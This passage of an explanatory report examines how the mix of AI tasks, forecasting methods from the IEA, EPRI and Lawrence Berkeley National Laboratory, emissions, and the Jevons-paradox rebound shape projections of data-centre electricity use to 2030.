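Changes in what people ask for can matter more than the number of users. The table covers one person who gives a model ten tasks a day. In the first row, all ten are chats of 500 tokens that use 0.25 watt-hours each. In the second, a hard reasoning question replaces one chat and uses 11 times the tokens and 23 times the energy, the ratios Chung and colleagues found between science questions and conversation. In the third, a session with a coding agent like Couch's replaces one chat and uses 592,000 tokens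 and an estimated 41 watt-hours.

| Ten tasks a day | Tokens | Energy (watt-hours) | Watt-hours per thousand tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten chats | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.50 |
| Nine chats and one reasoning question | 10,000 | 8.0 | 0.80 |
| Nine chats and one agent session | 596,500 | 43 | 0.07 |

The number of users and tasks is the same in all three rows, so counting either would show no growth. Token counts can understate or overstate the growth in energy use. With the reasoning question, tokens double but energy more than triples. With the agent session, tokens rise 119-fold but energy only 17-fold, because the agent mostly rereads cached text. The last row is the least certain, because estimates for Couch's session range from 12 to about 150 watt-hours depending on the assumptions about cached tokens. That range would make the day's energy 6 to 60 times the original.

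The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that over about a year, the major model providers' active users tripled and their revenue rose fivefold. The electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025. If it had grown in proportion to revenue, it would have risen by 400%. The figures don't cover the same things, since the data centres also train models and serve companies outside the revenue total, but the gap is wide enough to show that revenue was a poor guide to electricity use that year. At Google, total electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, although the energy used per median prompt had just fallen 33-fold.

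### How forecasters turn computing into electricity

The major forecasters avoid this problem by counting machines instead of tokens or dollars. The IEA starts from industry figures for past server shipments and forecasts for the next five years, and calculates how much electricity those servers will use. In its central case, annual shipments of AI chips in 2030 are 2.2 times the 2025 level, and providers add around 20 gigawatts of AI servers a year, not counting cooling. Data centres' electricity use rises from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to about 950 in 2030, or around 3% of world demand. AI-focused data centres use about 465 of the 950 terawatt-hours, roughly three times their 2025 use.

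Measuring hardware in gigawatts lets a forecaster estimate electricity use without knowing joules per FLOP. If the performance per watt of the whole fleet improved by 30% to 40% a year, it would do 4 to 5 times as much arithmetic per kilowatt-hour in 2030 as in 2025. Three times the electricity would then support 11 to 16 times the FLOPs. The real increase would be smaller because old chips stay in use, but a forecaster who scaled electricity with FLOPs would still overestimate electricity use by a large factor.

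If engineers halve the energy per task, an energy forecast based on server shipments doesn't change unless companies also buy fewer servers. The IEA models faster efficiency gains in a separate case, where demand for services grows as in its central case. Its two other cases assume faster adoption with fewer supply bottlenecks, and weak demand with slow construction.

The IEA calculates that ten billion chat queries a day, about four times what ChatGPT handled in mid-2025, would use around 3.6 terawatt-hours a year, even at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each. That is less than 1% of what data centres use now. The IEA concludes that most of the planned capacity must be for training, video, agents and other heavy work, but adds that the companies have not said how they will divide it. In the IEA presentation *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) also attributes the projected growth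 to new uses such as agents.

Agents could use that much electricity, but the number of sessions it would take is very uncertain. The full 465 terawatt-hours would power about 31 billion coding sessions like Couch's a day, or about 2 billion at the 600 watt-hours of Hausfather's median session. The IEA's estimates range from 0.05 watt-hours for a short text to about 50 for an agent task with reasoning. They are based on the AI Energy Score benchmark, which doesn't use batching, so they probably overstate what a busy service uses.

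The trend in energy per task is even harder to use in a forecast. The IEA reports that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If that continued until 2030 while the electricity use of AI data centres tripled, they could run 300,000 times as many of the same tasks. Growth that large seems unlikely, so energy per task will probably fall more slowly, tasks will require far more computation, or both.

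In *Powering Intelligence*, an EPRI brief, Blanford, Wilson and colleagues count the sites operating, under construction or planned in each US state, and vary the share of projects that companies will finish. EPRI's *Powering Intelligence 2026 FAQs* (2026) gives the assumptions behind their three scenarios.

| EPRI scenario for 2030 | Under construction | Advanced planning | Early planning | Share of US electricity |
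|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Most | 25% | None | 9% |
| Medium | All | 75% | 10% | 13% |
| High | All | All | 30% | 17% |

Data centres use 4% to 5% of American electricity today. In the scenarios, their nominal computing capacity grows from 35 to 44 gigawatts in 2024 to between 56 and 132 gigawatts by 2030, and their annual electricity use grows from 177 to 192 terawatt-hours to between 380 and 790. The totals include cryptocurrency mining, and EPRI estimates that AI accounts for only 15% to 25% of data centres' electricity use now.

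Converting capacity in gigawatts to electricity use requires an assumption about how hard the sites run. Dividing EPRI's estimates of electricity use by its capacity figures gives an average draw of 50% to 58% of nominal capacity in 2024, but 68% to 77% in 2030. If sites ran at the 2024 rate in 2030, they would use roughly 265 to 625 terawatt-hours, a fifth to a third less than EPRI projects. AI sites may well run harder than older centres, but EPRI warns that new centres take several years to fill and that their peak demand usually stays well below the announced figure.

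Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which based its 2024 projections on shipments of chips and equipment, gets similar results. It now projects that data centers will use 9.5% to 15% of American electricity by the end of the decade (Marshall 2026, *US data centers’ electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says*). The agreement is some evidence that the arithmetic is right. But shipments and construction projects both reflect the same investment plans, so both methods will give estimates that are too high if customers want less AI than the companies expect.

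Emissions depend on how the extra power is generated. According to EPRI, without commitments to clean power, natural gas would supply most of the growth, so each added megawatt-hour would emit about as much CO2 as today's grid average. At the American average of 341 grams per kilowatt-hour, the growth to 2030 would add about 65 to 205 million tonnes of CO2 a year. If the companies matched their use with carbon-free power hour by hour, developers would instead build mostly renewables and batteries, and nuclear plants where possible.

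The IEA expects emissions from the world's data centres to double to around 350 million tonnes in 2035, about 2% of the power sector's total. It expects their electricity use to double by 2030, so it assumes their power will get cleaner. In EPRI's high scenario, data centres in the United States alone would emit about 270 million tonnes at today's average carbon intensity.

### Does cheaper AI cancel the savings?

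In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's coal use, because people would use cheaper power for more things. The IEA applies this argument, known as the Jevons paradox, to AI. Efficiency lowers the cost of AI services, more people use them for more things, and total electricity use grows. The rebound is the share of the expected energy saving that extra use cancels. If a provider halves the energy per task and customers run 30% more tasks, energy use falls by 35% instead of 50%, a rebound of 30%. If customers run more than twice as many tasks, energy use rises.

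How much more people use language models depends on the price, which energy savings often barely change. Electricity was about 1.5% of what Wickham paid for Kimi K3. At that share, halving the electricity per task through better cooling or power supplies would lower the price by less than 1%, and customers would hardly notice. Electricity is also a small part of the cost in the IEA's figures. An advanced AI data centre costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, while a kilowatt running constantly for five years costs about $4,400 at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

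Saving chip time, by contrast, reduces both electricity use and most of the provider's costs. The table compares three changes, assuming that price elasticity (the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%) is constant and that the provider passes on all its savings.

| Price elasticity | Electricity per task halves, chip time unchanged | Chip time and electricity per task both halve | Competition halves the price, nothing else changes |
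|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 times the energy | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 4.0 |

When elasticity is above one, saving chip time increases total energy use. The last column matters because Gundlach and colleagues attribute part of the recent price fall to competition. Price cuts from competition bring in more users without making any task more efficient, so they can only raise energy use.

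Elasticity looks high from the growth figures, but it could be much lower. If revenue rose fivefold in a year while the price of a given quality fell fivefold, customers must have bought about 25 times as much, which would imply an elasticity of 2. But models also became able to do work that no earlier model could do at any price, and many customers chose the newest models, whose cost was rising. Some of the fivefold growth would therefore have happened without cheaper tokens.

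An estimate of the rebound in energy use has to cover the whole market's response to lower prices, including people who start using AI for something they previously did another way. A single host's price cut doesn't show that response either. When Wafer halved its price for Kimi K3 in the autumn of 2026, any traffic it gained may have come from the model's other hosts. Those customers would have used the same energy elsewhere, apart from differences between the hosts' machines.

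While chips are scarce, extra use can cancel almost all the energy saved by greater efficiency, however strongly demand responds to price. The IEA expects a shortage of the fast memory in AI chips to last until at least late 2027, and cites estimates that current production can support about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year. If customers are waiting for capacity, a provider that halves the chip time per task can fill the freed time with other work. The servers then draw about as much power as before but serve twice as many tasks.

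Greater efficiency still reduces the emissions from each task, as its defenders argue. A company with a fixed amount of work, such as summarising the same number of customer calls every month, has no rebound of its own. Others get some value from the extra tasks they run, so a rise in total energy use doesn't mean that the efficiency was wasted. But per-task figures cannot show whether total emissions are falling. The IEA's high-efficiency case doesn't test the rebound argument, because it assumes the same demand for AI services as the central case.

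Rebound can also occur outside data centres. If AI makes the economy grow faster, people will buy more goods and travel more, which the IEA estimates could raise world energy demand by 1% to 4% in 2035. But well-documented uses of AI could save about 13 exajoules a year by then, or 3% of the energy that final users consume today, if companies overcome the barriers to adopting them. That is about 3,600 terawatt-hours, nearly four times the electricity the IEA expects all data centres to use in 2030.
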